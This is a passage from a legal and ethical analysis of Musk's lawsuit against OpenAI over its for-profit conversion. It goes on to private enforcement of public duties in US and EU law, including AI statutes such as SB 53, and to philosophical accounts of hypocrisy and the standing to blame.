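In late 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's planned conversion until the trial. To get one, a claimant must usually show that he is likely to win. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that Musk had emails about the nonprofit but no gift agreement setting out any restrictions. On 4 March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction. According to Courthouse News, she rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" that it had solicited the gifts on specific terms, but she found the emails too weak to justify such a drastic order. She wrote that it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed at all, as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

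She nevertheless took the public's interest seriously. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) quotes her as agreeing that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when the public's money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She offered an early trial on the charity claim, although the whole case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028. In Stanford Law School's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, took the ruling to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence.

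While the judge was considering the injunction, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.5 billion for the assets he was asking her to protect. OpenAI's side asked her to take the offer into account because they thought it plainly showed that he wanted the technology for himself, Local News Matters reports. She refused the injunction without needing to consider the offer.

The offer hurt him more with the attorney general of California. Musk and Zilis had applied to become relators, and the attorney general's office refused in a letter of 14 April 2025. OpenAI filed the letter with the court the next day, with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. She thought Musk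 appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use. "As a general rule," she added, "a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought."

Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same. Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he also listed other opponents of the conversion, including labour groups, charitable groups and former OpenAI employees. Some of those former employees had filed a brief in the case. In June the office declined to reconsider. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that Noble wrote that no statute provided for reconsideration and that she was answering only as a courtesy.

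The lawyer's explanation of the bid is coherent, because a higher offer would have helped the charity get a fair price if OpenAI was going to sell its charitable assets anyway. But the objection to Musk as a relator remains. A relator sues in the name of the state and should want whatever outcome is best for the public, and Musk was ready to buy the assets in one of the possible outcomes.

The refusal did not mean that the attorney general approved of OpenAI's plan, and his office kept its own power to examine the conversion. Musk could also still sue as a donor, because the rule about a personal stake applies only to relators, who bring the public's claim. His connection to the money, which made him unsuitable for that role, gave him a claim of his own.

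### The order that let the case go to trial

OpenAI then asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial. A judge may grant it only if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, and must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the request. When she refused in January 2026, she therefore settled, for her court, that Musk had standing, but found only that he might be able to prove the rest.

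OpenAI's most technical argument was that Musk had never given it the money. He had first donated through YC.org, which received gifts for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds run by the investment firms Vanguard and Fidelity. When a donor puts money into this kind of charitable account, he gets a tax deduction and the firm becomes the money's owner. He may recommend which charities receive it, but the firm doesn't have to follow his advice. Federal courts hear only claimants who have a real stake of their own in a dispute, and OpenAI argued that Musk had given up his stake in return for the deduction.

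It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor complained that the firm running his fund charged excessive fees. The appeal court held that he could not sue because his right to advise had never covered the money spent on fees. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's position was different because he was suing the charity that received the money, not the firm that had held it, and had used his right to advise by directing the gifts to OpenAI. The lower court in *Pinkert* had also distinguished that donor from one who attaches a restriction to a gift and sues to enforce it. She wrote that letting an intermediary end a donor's standing "would significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

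That is a sensible result for donors in general, many of whom give through such funds, but it leaves them in a rather comfortable position. For tax purposes, the money stops being theirs when it enters the account, yet they can sue years later over how a charity used it.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given money to support its work in general. Under the Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is unrestricted. Musk replied that he had given on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, publishing its technology for others to use. OpenAI thought these terms added nothing to its general mission, because its founding documents already contained similar aims.

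Gonzalez Rogers rejected the idea that a donor's purpose must differ from the charity's. She noted that a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, even though the hospital does medical research anyway. Whether Musk had attached his two terms was a question for the trial. He relied mainly on his own testimony and the founders' early correspondence, which were weaker evidence than a signed agreement would have been.

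The claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped with a breach also survived. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had seen a plan for a commercial venture and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". This document is among the more telling in the case because Scott had no part in the founders' quarrel. It shows what an informed outsider assumed the donors wanted, but not what conditions they had put on their gifts.

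### A donor with a promise, or a competitor with a lawsuit

At the trial, each side told a story about Musk that fitted many of the same facts. The strongest version of Musk's story begins in September 2017, when he emailed OpenAI's leaders that he would stop funding the charity unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. They assured him that they supported the nonprofit structure, and he kept paying their rent. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into a for-profit company, whose investors had to receive more than $250 billion before the charity shared in what was left. Musk told the court, "I gave them free funding to create a startup" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). If donors cannot object to something like this, a charity can raise money by promising to stay a nonprofit and then use it to build a business.

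In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk also changed his request, asking that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. Gold and Delouya put the sum at more than $130 billion, while CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives $150 billion. The change partly answered the attorney general's complaint of a year earlier, since Musk would no longer have received the money. But he still wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the 2025 restructuring, which would have seriously disrupted a company that competed with his own.

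OpenAI's lawyers argued that the promise was an afterthought and that Musk was suing to slow down a competitor. He had founded xAI in 2023 and sued the following year. The lawyers said he had pushed for a for-profit arm, tried to get control of it and left when he failed. The emails support part of this, since he had proposed the link with Tesla. The trial also produced text messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed possibly buying OpenAI together.

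OpenAI could also point to a separate case in which xAI accused it of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's engineers. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to take secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The dismissal doesn't mean that claims in other cases are weak, but it makes it easier to believe that xAI is using the courts against a rival.

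OpenAI answered that a nonprofit board still ran the company and that the mission had not changed. CBS News reports that Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who teach law at New York University and Harvard, told the court they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company and its partnership with Microsoft. They said the arrangement had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That is a good answer to the charge that the charity lost money, but a weaker one to a donor who says he paid for open research and a nonprofit, because a rich charity may still have abandoned the work he wanted to support.

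Both accounts could be true. Musk may have received a real promise in 2017 and decided to enforce it in 2024 because he had become a competitor. OpenAI's account is most persuasive on his timing, because he did little about the for-profit arm when he heard about it in 2019 and sued only after he had a rival business.

### The verdict on the time limit

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases and Microsoft eight. Judge Gonzalez Rogers chose not to hold a separate trial on whether Musk had sued in time, so nine jurors heard evidence on the whole dispute for about three weeks. When Musk's lawyer asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could testify about, she replied that existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, was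 outside the scope of the trial. The case concerned gifts and promises, so a verdict for Musk would not have established whether OpenAI's technology was safe.

The jury was advisory because Musk was asking mainly for remedies such as restitution, which American law leaves to the judge. Gonzalez Rogers could therefore have rejected the jurors' findings. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, the jurors first had to decide whether the charitable trust claim came too late, and then whether the claim for unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI's side had unfairly kept a benefit, did too. If they answered yes, they were to skip the questions on the verdict form about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

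On 18 May they unanimously answered yes to both in less than two hours. A claimant had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the resulting cut-off dates.

| Claim | Against | Cut-off date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 2021 | Too late |
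| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | November 2021 | Failed with the trust claim |

Under California's discovery rule, the time limit for suing can start when the claimant learns of the facts, or should have learned of them, rather than on the day of the wrong. Musk said he grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. According to Gold and Delouya, the jury found that he had known as early as 2021 of the conduct he complained about.

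OpenAI had plenty of evidence for an early date. Musk had testified before the trial that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being "swindled". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, though he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020, eleven months before the earliest cut-off date, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

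Musk replied that he had known of a for-profit arm but not of its scale. According to the message he received about the 2019 announcement, investors "should never expect a profit". In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, or that nearly all the charity's assets had moved. This justified putting the question to a jury. But the time limit depends on when a reasonable person would have started asking questions, and a donor who believes that a company has captured his charity has reason to ask them immediately.

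To show that the founders had made Musk a promise, his lawyers relied on his suspicions in 2017 and his demand for a commitment. But evidence that he had clearly seen the danger then made it harder to argue that he could not have discovered the breach before August 2021.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and confirmed it in a written order on 20 May. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed, because nobody can be liable for helping with a breach that the claimant cannot establish (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

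Both sides then claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors had not ruled on Musk's motives. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, which the jurors had not decided either. Time limits are more than a technicality, because memories fade and other people make plans on the assumption that an arrangement will stand. By the time Musk sued, investors had put billions of dollars into the structure he wanted undone.

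In this federal judge's view, a donor who claims to have created a charitable trust may sue to enforce it in California, even if he gave through an intermediary and now competes with the charity. The court also ruled that Musk sued too late. It did not decide whether he attached conditions to his gifts, whether those conditions created a trust, or whether OpenAI broke the trust's terms. The judge came closest to answering these questions with her "toss-up" assessment in March 2025 and her finding in January 2026 that the facts were in dispute, but neither was a judgment for one side.

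### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he argued that the ruling set a precedent for looting charities. Any such precedent would be narrower than he suggested, because the verdict gives no protection against a donor who sues in time. DW reports that Gonzalez Rogers indicated an appeal might be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact supported by solid evidence.

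Musk must also get permission to appeal or wait until the whole case is over, which is normally the only time a party can appeal, because the court split the case into two phases. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a final judgment on the charity claims alone. By mid-August 2026 she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. Reports that summer of an appeal by xAI concerned the separate suit over trade secrets.

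The second phase is mainly about competition, not charity. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing its rivals and by making exclusive deals over technology and computing power. They also allege unfair competition and false advertising. In June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt about the remaining claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller argument before deciding. OpenAI has counterclaimed for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects. Musk and xAI denied the counterclaims in a filing of 10 August.

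xAI is well suited to bring these claims. Competition law protects the process by which companies compete, and a rival shut out of a market by exclusive deals is often the first to suffer and the best informed about the harm. Musk's position as a competitor made him a doubtful guardian of a charity, but it is the basis of these claims. He and xAI would still have to prove that the deals harmed competition, not just xAI.

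On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor to mediate a settlement. He can mediate every claim without a final judgment, which can include the charity dispute as well as the competition claims. The talks are confidential, and he will tell the court only whether they took place and whether they succeeded. If they fail, he is to help manage the rest of the case, particularly the competition claims. A settlement could end the dispute on terms that suit both Musk and OpenAI, without a court deciding in this case whether OpenAI had honored its commitments to its donors.

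## When the law lets an interested party act for the public

Musk sued over OpenAI's charitable purpose as a donor, and being a competitor counted against him. In some other areas of American law, a company can sue because it is a competitor. Legislators and judges have often relied on people with money at stake to enforce duties meant to benefit everyone, because few others will go to the trouble.

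### A rival station, coal buyers and paid informers

The approach owes much to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had allowed a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, to open a radio station. Sanders Brothers, which already ran a station across the Mississippi, complained that the area had too little advertising to support both. The FCC replied that a rival's lost income was no reason to refuse a licence, and that the rival therefore had no right to appeal.

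The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that lost income was no ground for refusing a licence, but it let Sanders Brothers appeal anyway. The Court explained that Congress had created the licensing system because frequencies are scarce and stations that ignore one another's signals spoil reception, not to protect stations from competition. But the law allowed an appeal by anyone whose interests a licence harmed. The Court suggested that Congress might have thought only a rival facing a financial loss would have enough reason to tell a court about the FCC's legal errors. Sanders Brothers still had to show that the FCC had made such an error, and it lost.

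In *Scripps-Howard Radio v. FCC* (1942), the Court added that such claimants appear only as representatives of the public interest. An appeals court still read the Communications Act this way in 2026, when it repeated that the act created no new private rights. The opinion is quoted in Syfert's *Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n v. Sanders Bros. Radio Station*, an online record of later citations.

In *Associated Industries of New York State, Inc. v. Ickes*, Jerome Frank (1943), a federal appeal judge, called these claimants "private Attorney Generals". An association of New York companies, many of them large users of coal, had challenged federal orders on minimum coal prices. Frank reasoned that Congress could let private people sue to stop officials from exceeding their powers, even if the only aim was to protect the public. The Supreme Court set his judgment aside later that year, in *Ickes v. Associated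 Industries of New York State, Inc* (1943), because the coal law had expired and left nothing to decide, but the term remained in use. Under a California rule based on the idea, a judge may make the losing side pay the lawyers of someone who enforced an important public right, if the cost was out of proportion to that person's own stake.

The False Claims Act rewards private enforcers. Congress passed it in 1863, after contractors had cheated the Union army, and it lets a private person, often an employee, sue a company that has defrauded the federal government. This person is called a relator, as in California charity cases. California's attorney general turned Musk down partly because a relator should have no personal stake, but Congress deliberately gave relators one in the federal act. The relator usually gets 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government takes over the case,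 and 25 to 30 percent if it stays out. The company normally owes three times the government's loss, so a relator could receive between $4.5 million and $9 million on a $10 million fraud, before any added penalties.

An employee could sue under this act if they knew that an AI company had faked test results to get paid under a defence contract, but not if they knew only that a model endangered the public, because the act covers only fraud against the government. Some judges also doubt that Congress may let private people enforce the law on the public's behalf. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that relators exercise executive power without a proper appointment, which resembles the complaint that nobody elected them, and the case went to appeal. Defenders of the act reply that the Department of Justice can take over a relator's case or have it dismissed.

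### Claimants with no money at stake

After *Sanders Brothers*, the FCC heard from stations that stood to lose money or suffer interference, but audiences had no such right. A dispute over WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, changed that. When its owners applied to renew their licence, representatives of local Black residents asked the FCC to refuse. According to a *Michigan Law Review* note, *Administrative Law-Community Representatives Have Standing To Challenge FCC License Renewal*, they said the station had consistently broken the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to present all sides of controversial public issues. The FCC held that the representatives had no more at stake than other members of the public.

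In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), an appeal court in Washington rejected the FCC's claim that it could represent listeners itself. Judge Warren Burger thought experience had shown otherwise, and he saw no reason to admit people with an economic interest and exclude the audience the system existed to serve. To keep the numbers manageable, he let the FCC choose which responsible community groups to hear. The FCC renewed the station's licence anyway, and in 1969 the same court overturned the renewal.

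The Supreme Court was stricter in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had sued to stop a $35 million Disney ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. It relied on its long record of protecting such places and did not claim that its members used the valley. The Court held that concern about a problem, however expert, is not an injury. Harm to someone's enjoyment of a landscape could count, but the claimant had to be among the people harmed. The Court read the radio cases the same way, as allowing a claimant with a financial loss to sue and then argue for the public interest. The Sierra Club amended its complaint to mention members who visited the valley and continued the suit.

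*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) set out the test for standing that federal courts still apply. A claimant needs a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent. The challenged conduct must be the cause, and a court order must be likely to remedy the injury. Two members of a wildlife group had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where projects with American support threatened crocodiles and elephants, and they hoped to return some day. The Court held that this hope was not enough without definite plans.

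The statute in *Lujan* authorized any person to sue, but Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress cannot turn everyone's interest in lawful government into an individual right to sue. He feared that judges would otherwise take over the president's job of seeing that officials obey the law. These limits bind only federal courts, and some states let more people sue.

As a result, a rival may be able to bring a case in federal court that an ordinary citizen cannot. Suppose Congress required a licence for each new frontier model, and an agency granted one to OpenAI after a botched safety test. xAI could argue that it would lose customers. A citizen who feared that criminals would use the model to empty her bank account would probably fail, because she could not show that she would be one of the victims. In the example of the 100 people, ten will lose their savings, but none of them can prove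 before the release that they will be among the ten.

xAI would still need a law that covered it. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has generally required a claimant's interest to be at least arguably among those that the statute protects or regulates, and a court might find that a law purely about safety has nothing to do with a rival's sales. Congress could avoid the problem by giving rivals an express right of appeal, as it did for radio.

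A rival's help is also selective. xAI would have good reason to challenge OpenAI's licence, but none to challenge a rule that relaxed testing requirements for every developer, including xAI. No competitor would appeal against such a rule, even though it might do the public more harm than the licence.

The False Claims Act partly avoids the personal-injury requirement, since it lets relators sue even though they have usually lost nothing. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court said that the hope of a reward was not itself an injury, but that relators could sue because Congress had in effect assigned them part of the government's own claim.

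Letting anyone sue for the public does not guarantee disinterested claimants. Until 2004, California's unfair competition law let anyone sue a business on behalf of the general public, even if they had lost nothing themselves. Some lawyers used it to sue small businesses, including car repair shops and restaurants, over minor violations and then press them for quick settlements. These lawyers had suffered no injury, but they had a strong financial interest in suing. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which limits private suits under that law to people who have lost money or property.

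### Bad motives and the antitrust-injury rule

Judges seldom ask why someone is suing. Sanders Brothers' wish to be rid of a competitor didn't matter, because it could win only by showing that the FCC had broken the law. The False Claims Act regulates relators, the private people who sue on the government's behalf, partly through their reward. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of taking part in it gets nothing.

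Motive does matter when a company claims that a rival is using lawsuits to harm it. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court set a demanding test for treating a suit as a sham that can itself break competition law. A judge must first find that no reasonable person could have expected the suit to succeed, and only then considers whether the claimant meant to use the burden of the proceedings to harm a competitor. A claim that survived summary judgment, as Musk's charity claim did, would be hard to call a sham under this test, whatever his reasons for bringing it.

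Competition (antitrust) law separates a rival's grievance from the public's by requiring a claimant to prove antitrust injury, meaning harm of the kind the law exists to prevent, arising from whatever makes the defendant's conduct illegal. The US Supreme Court set this requirement in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, had taken over bowling centres that owed it money. Competing centres sued for the profits they would have made if the failing centres had closed. The Court refused to compensate them because their losses came from increased competition.

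The rule will matter in a Texas case that two of Musk's companies, X Corp, which runs his social media business, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, filed in August 2025. They sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone. In their complaint, quoted in MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026), they describe the arrangement as exclusive. They argue that ChatGPT alone receives billions of prompts from iPhone users, which makes it hard for competitors such as xAI's Grok to grow and improve. If an unlawful exclusive deal kept Grok off the iPhone, xAI's lost users would be the right kind of injury, because iPhone owners would also have lost a choice. If iPhone owners preferred ChatGPT, xAI would have suffered only from competition.

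A lawsuit can also give a company access to its rival's secrets. Musk's companies asked for OpenAI's source code, which they said would help show whether Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray denied the request, finding the code irrelevant and the request out of proportion to the case. According to MacTech, he said the companies could seek evidence about integrating Grok without "unfettered access" to the code.

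X and SpaceXAI's antitrust claims against Apple ended on 14 September 2026, while the case against OpenAI continued (Katz, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). The settlement terms are confidential (Infobae, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*, 2026), so iPhone owners cannot tell whether the deal benefited them. A private claimant can usually settle without showing a judge that the public gains, even if the lawsuit alleged harm to the public.

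OpenAI has asked the judge, Mark Pittman, to rule for it without a trial, arguing that the iPhone deal isn't exclusive. Musk's companies answered in October that a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive and how far it shut out competitors (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix iPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). If the claims survive, the jury trial will start on 15 March 2027 and last no more than three or four days, Infobae reports.

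Customers can bring antitrust claims too. In California, AI users have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many in the same position. They say the companies broke competition law through a "pace the frontier" collaboration that slows AI development, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration, a private procedure that companies often write into their terms of service. It also asked to separate itself from the case, but the judge refused, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Even if a court lets these users represent a class of customers, they will not represent the public's view on how fast AI should advance, because they want faster development and many other people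 want it slower.

### Approved consumer groups in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) requires each member country to let "qualified entities", usually consumer organisations, sue businesses that break EU rules protecting consumers. These groups can seek an injunction, which orders a business to stop a practice, or redress such as compensation. For an injunction, they need not prove that any consumer has lost anything, so a claim that an American federal court would dismiss for lack of an injury could go ahead in Europe.

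An organisation that wants to sue across borders must be a nonprofit with at least a year of public work for consumers. It must also publish its funding sources and be independent of anyone, other than consumers, with an economic interest in the case. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, mention traders and hedge funds as influences to keep out. National authorities must check at least every five years that the organisation still qualifies, and the company it sues can question its independence in court.

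The directive also bars outside funders from backing a redress case against a competitor or a company on which they depend. If SpaceX paid a consumer group to seek compensation for ChatGPT users, a court could require the group to give up the money or deny it standing in that case. The users would keep their own rights. The court must also examine any redress settlement, a safeguard missing from the deal between Musk's companies and Apple.

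The protection is weaker for injunctions. The ban on funding by a competitor covers only suits for redress, and each country may decide whether the independence test applies to groups that sue in their own country. A suit can count as domestic even if the defendant is based elsewhere in the EU. Unless national law forbids it, a developer might therefore pay a local group to seek an injunction against a rival's product. The injunction could be worth more to the developer than any compensation the users might win.

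Article 110 of the EU's AI Act adds the whole act to the list of laws that qualified entities can enforce. But the EU directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A parent who uses a chatbot at home counts as a consumer, while a professional illustrator who objects to how a developer used her work probably does not. A qualified entity would also have to show that the rule it relied on protects consumers.

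*Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap* (Nikiforov, 2026) argues that EU law is still poorly suited to the harms algorithms cause. An algorithm may sort people into groups and treat some of them worse, but remedies under data protection law depend on identifiable individuals. People who do not know that a model has grouped them will find it hard to ask anyone to represent them.

### Who may enforce the AI laws

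California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident may owe up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, which is modest for these companies. OpenAI took in about $1 million in revenue every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

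The act gives private people little directly. Certain employees who work on safety can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. The bill's text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models large developers*, also exempts incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public records law. An outsider can't sue for the penalty and, because of this exemption, may never see the evidence that would persuade the attorney general to sue. A customer or competitor that lost money might try to use a breach of SB 53 in a claim under California's unfair competition law, but the developer would answer that the legislature had left enforcement to the attorney general.

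The New York Legislature's *§ 1422* (2026) also relies on the attorney general to enforce the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and gives private people no right to sue over a violation. Legislators first set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul to cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Both states avoid the risk of rivals or opportunistic lawyers suing developers for their own ends, but, as with charities, a violation may go unpunished if the attorney general does not act.

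The EU also lets people complain to officials, but companies have a channel that the public lacks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on someone else's model report a developer that has failed to document its model or, if the model is among the most advanced, to assess its risks. Anyone can use the Commission's general form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes complaints about those duties. A small business that builds a chatbot on a frontier model can therefore file a formal complaint about missing safety tests, while a person who uses the chatbot has to find another way to alert the Commission.

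### Friend-of-the-court briefs

People with no right to sue can still try to influence someone else's case by filing a friend-of-the-court brief (*amicus curiae*), which offers the court information or arguments. The writer does not need to have suffered an injury, but the judge may refuse or ignore the brief.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to consider a brief supporting Musk. They had worked at the company at various times between 2018 and 2024. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would violate OpenAI's mission, and said the company's leaders had told staff that this control was essential and had used it to recruit people. Musk left the board in 2018, so he could not have supplied much of this evidence himself. But the evidence was about what OpenAI had told its staff, and it could not show what conditions Musk had attached to his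 gifts.

A brief can also make a party's own argument look independently supported. Federal appeals courts therefore require most private groups that file one to say whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and who helped pay for it. If Musk's charity claims reached the Ninth Circuit and the former employees supported him again, they would have to disclose any money he contributed to the brief.

The former employees gave up control over the case in return for easy access to the court. They could not demand documents, question Altman under oath or appeal. When the jury found that Musk had sued too late, the former employees had no claim of their own to pursue.

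## Hypocrisy, conflict of interest and bias: three charges against a critic

Outside the courtroom, a critic's motives often get more attention than the criticism. After the verdict in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit hypocritical and an attempt to sabotage a competitor. These are different charges. Hypocrisy counts against a person's right to blame others. A conflict of interest, a term people often use for a rival's financial stake, is a reason to stop taking someone's judgment on trust. Critics of AI companies are also accused of bias, which means that their judgment has actually gone wrong. Even if all three charges are true, a critic could still be right about OpenAI.

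### Attacking the critic instead of the criticism

Logicians call an argument *ad hominem* when it attacks the person who makes a claim. The Canadian logician Douglas Walton, who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), did not think every such argument is a fallacy. He was particularly interested in the circumstantial kind, which points to a conflict between what people argue and how they behave. In his standard example, a parent tells a child not to smoke, and the child replies that the parent smokes. The child has a fair point about the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless, since the medical evidence is the same whoever reports it.

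Walton suggested testing these arguments by asking whether the person's words and conduct really clash, whether the person can explain the clash, and whether the person's own argument depends on their credibility. Musk's testimony about what the founders promised him in conversation depends heavily on his credibility, but his complaint that OpenAI moved nearly all its intellectual property into a for-profit company doesn't, because anyone can check the documents.

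Walton treated an allegation of bias as a separate type of argument. In his example, Wilma argues that people exaggerate the damage from acid rain and that preventing it would cost too much, and Bob points out that she is president of a coal company. Bob has given listeners a reason to check Wilma's figures and ask what she has left out, but he has not shown that any figure is wrong or how far they should discount what she says.

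### Who is entitled to blame

The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained how someone can make a true accusation while being in no position to make it. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), he discussed an Israeli ambassador who had said on British radio that no grievance could justify deliberately killing civilians. Cohen did not dispute the principle, but he asked whether the ambassador could condemn Palestinian terrorists, since condemning an act is more than expressing the opinion that it was wrong. He thought the accused could deflect a condemnation by replying that the critic had done something similar or shared responsibility for the act itself, though neither reply would make the act right.

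In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that people have the right to blame one another because they are moral equals. They define a hypocrite as someone who tends to blame others but not himself for breaking a rule, with no good reason for the difference. They argue that he rejects moral equality by exempting himself, and so loses the right to blame others for breaking that rule.

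Patrick Todd wanted an explanation that would cover complicity as well as hypocrisy. In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), he argues that critics lack standing when they are not committed to the values they invoke. To be committed in his sense, a person must agree with the value and also be influenced by it in what they do. Todd's account seems to differ from Fritz and Miller's over a liar who blames himself as sharply as he blames others but makes no effort to stop lying. Fritz and Miller's argument gives no reason to deny him standing, because he treats everyone equally, but Todd could doubt that he is committed to honesty.

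Macalester Bell argues in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013) that the idea of standing is a mistake. People blame one another to mark a wrong, protest against it, teach something or get the wrongdoer to change, and she points out that a hypocrite can do all of this. Hypocrisy is still a fault that others may criticise, but the accused can't use it as an excuse to ignore what they have done.

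Whether Musk is a hypocrite depends on which rule he accuses OpenAI of breaking. If the rule is that nobody should develop powerful AI for private profit, he breaks it himself. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, speaking without the jury present, called the entire trial a "gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company "in the exact space", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). That company, xAI, began as a Nevada benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024, within months of Musk's first lawsuit.

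Musk relied on a narrower rule in court, that people who collect money for a charity should not turn the results into a business for themselves. He does not break this rule by running xAI, because xAI raised its money from investors who expected a profit.

Musk's conduct in 2017 is more damaging. OpenAI was already a charity when he proposed attaching it to Tesla, and Law360 reports trial evidence that the founders argued over whether he would have "unilateral control" of a for-profit arm. If he would have accepted under his own control what he condemns under Altman's, he fits Fritz and Miller's description. On Todd's account, the $38 million he gave is good evidence that he was committed to the charity at the time, but weak evidence that he still was in 2024. Cohen's point about shared responsibility also applies, because Musk gave OpenAI another reason to look for investors when he stopped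 his quarterly gifts.

Philosophers usually discuss blame between two people, one of whom has wronged the other or the values they share. Here the possible victims include the public, which had no part in the 2017 proposals. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have a good answer to Musk personally and still owe everyone else an explanation. Bell's view is the most convincing on this point, because otherwise a charity's directors could escape blame whenever their accuser had also behaved badly.

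### Unclean hands

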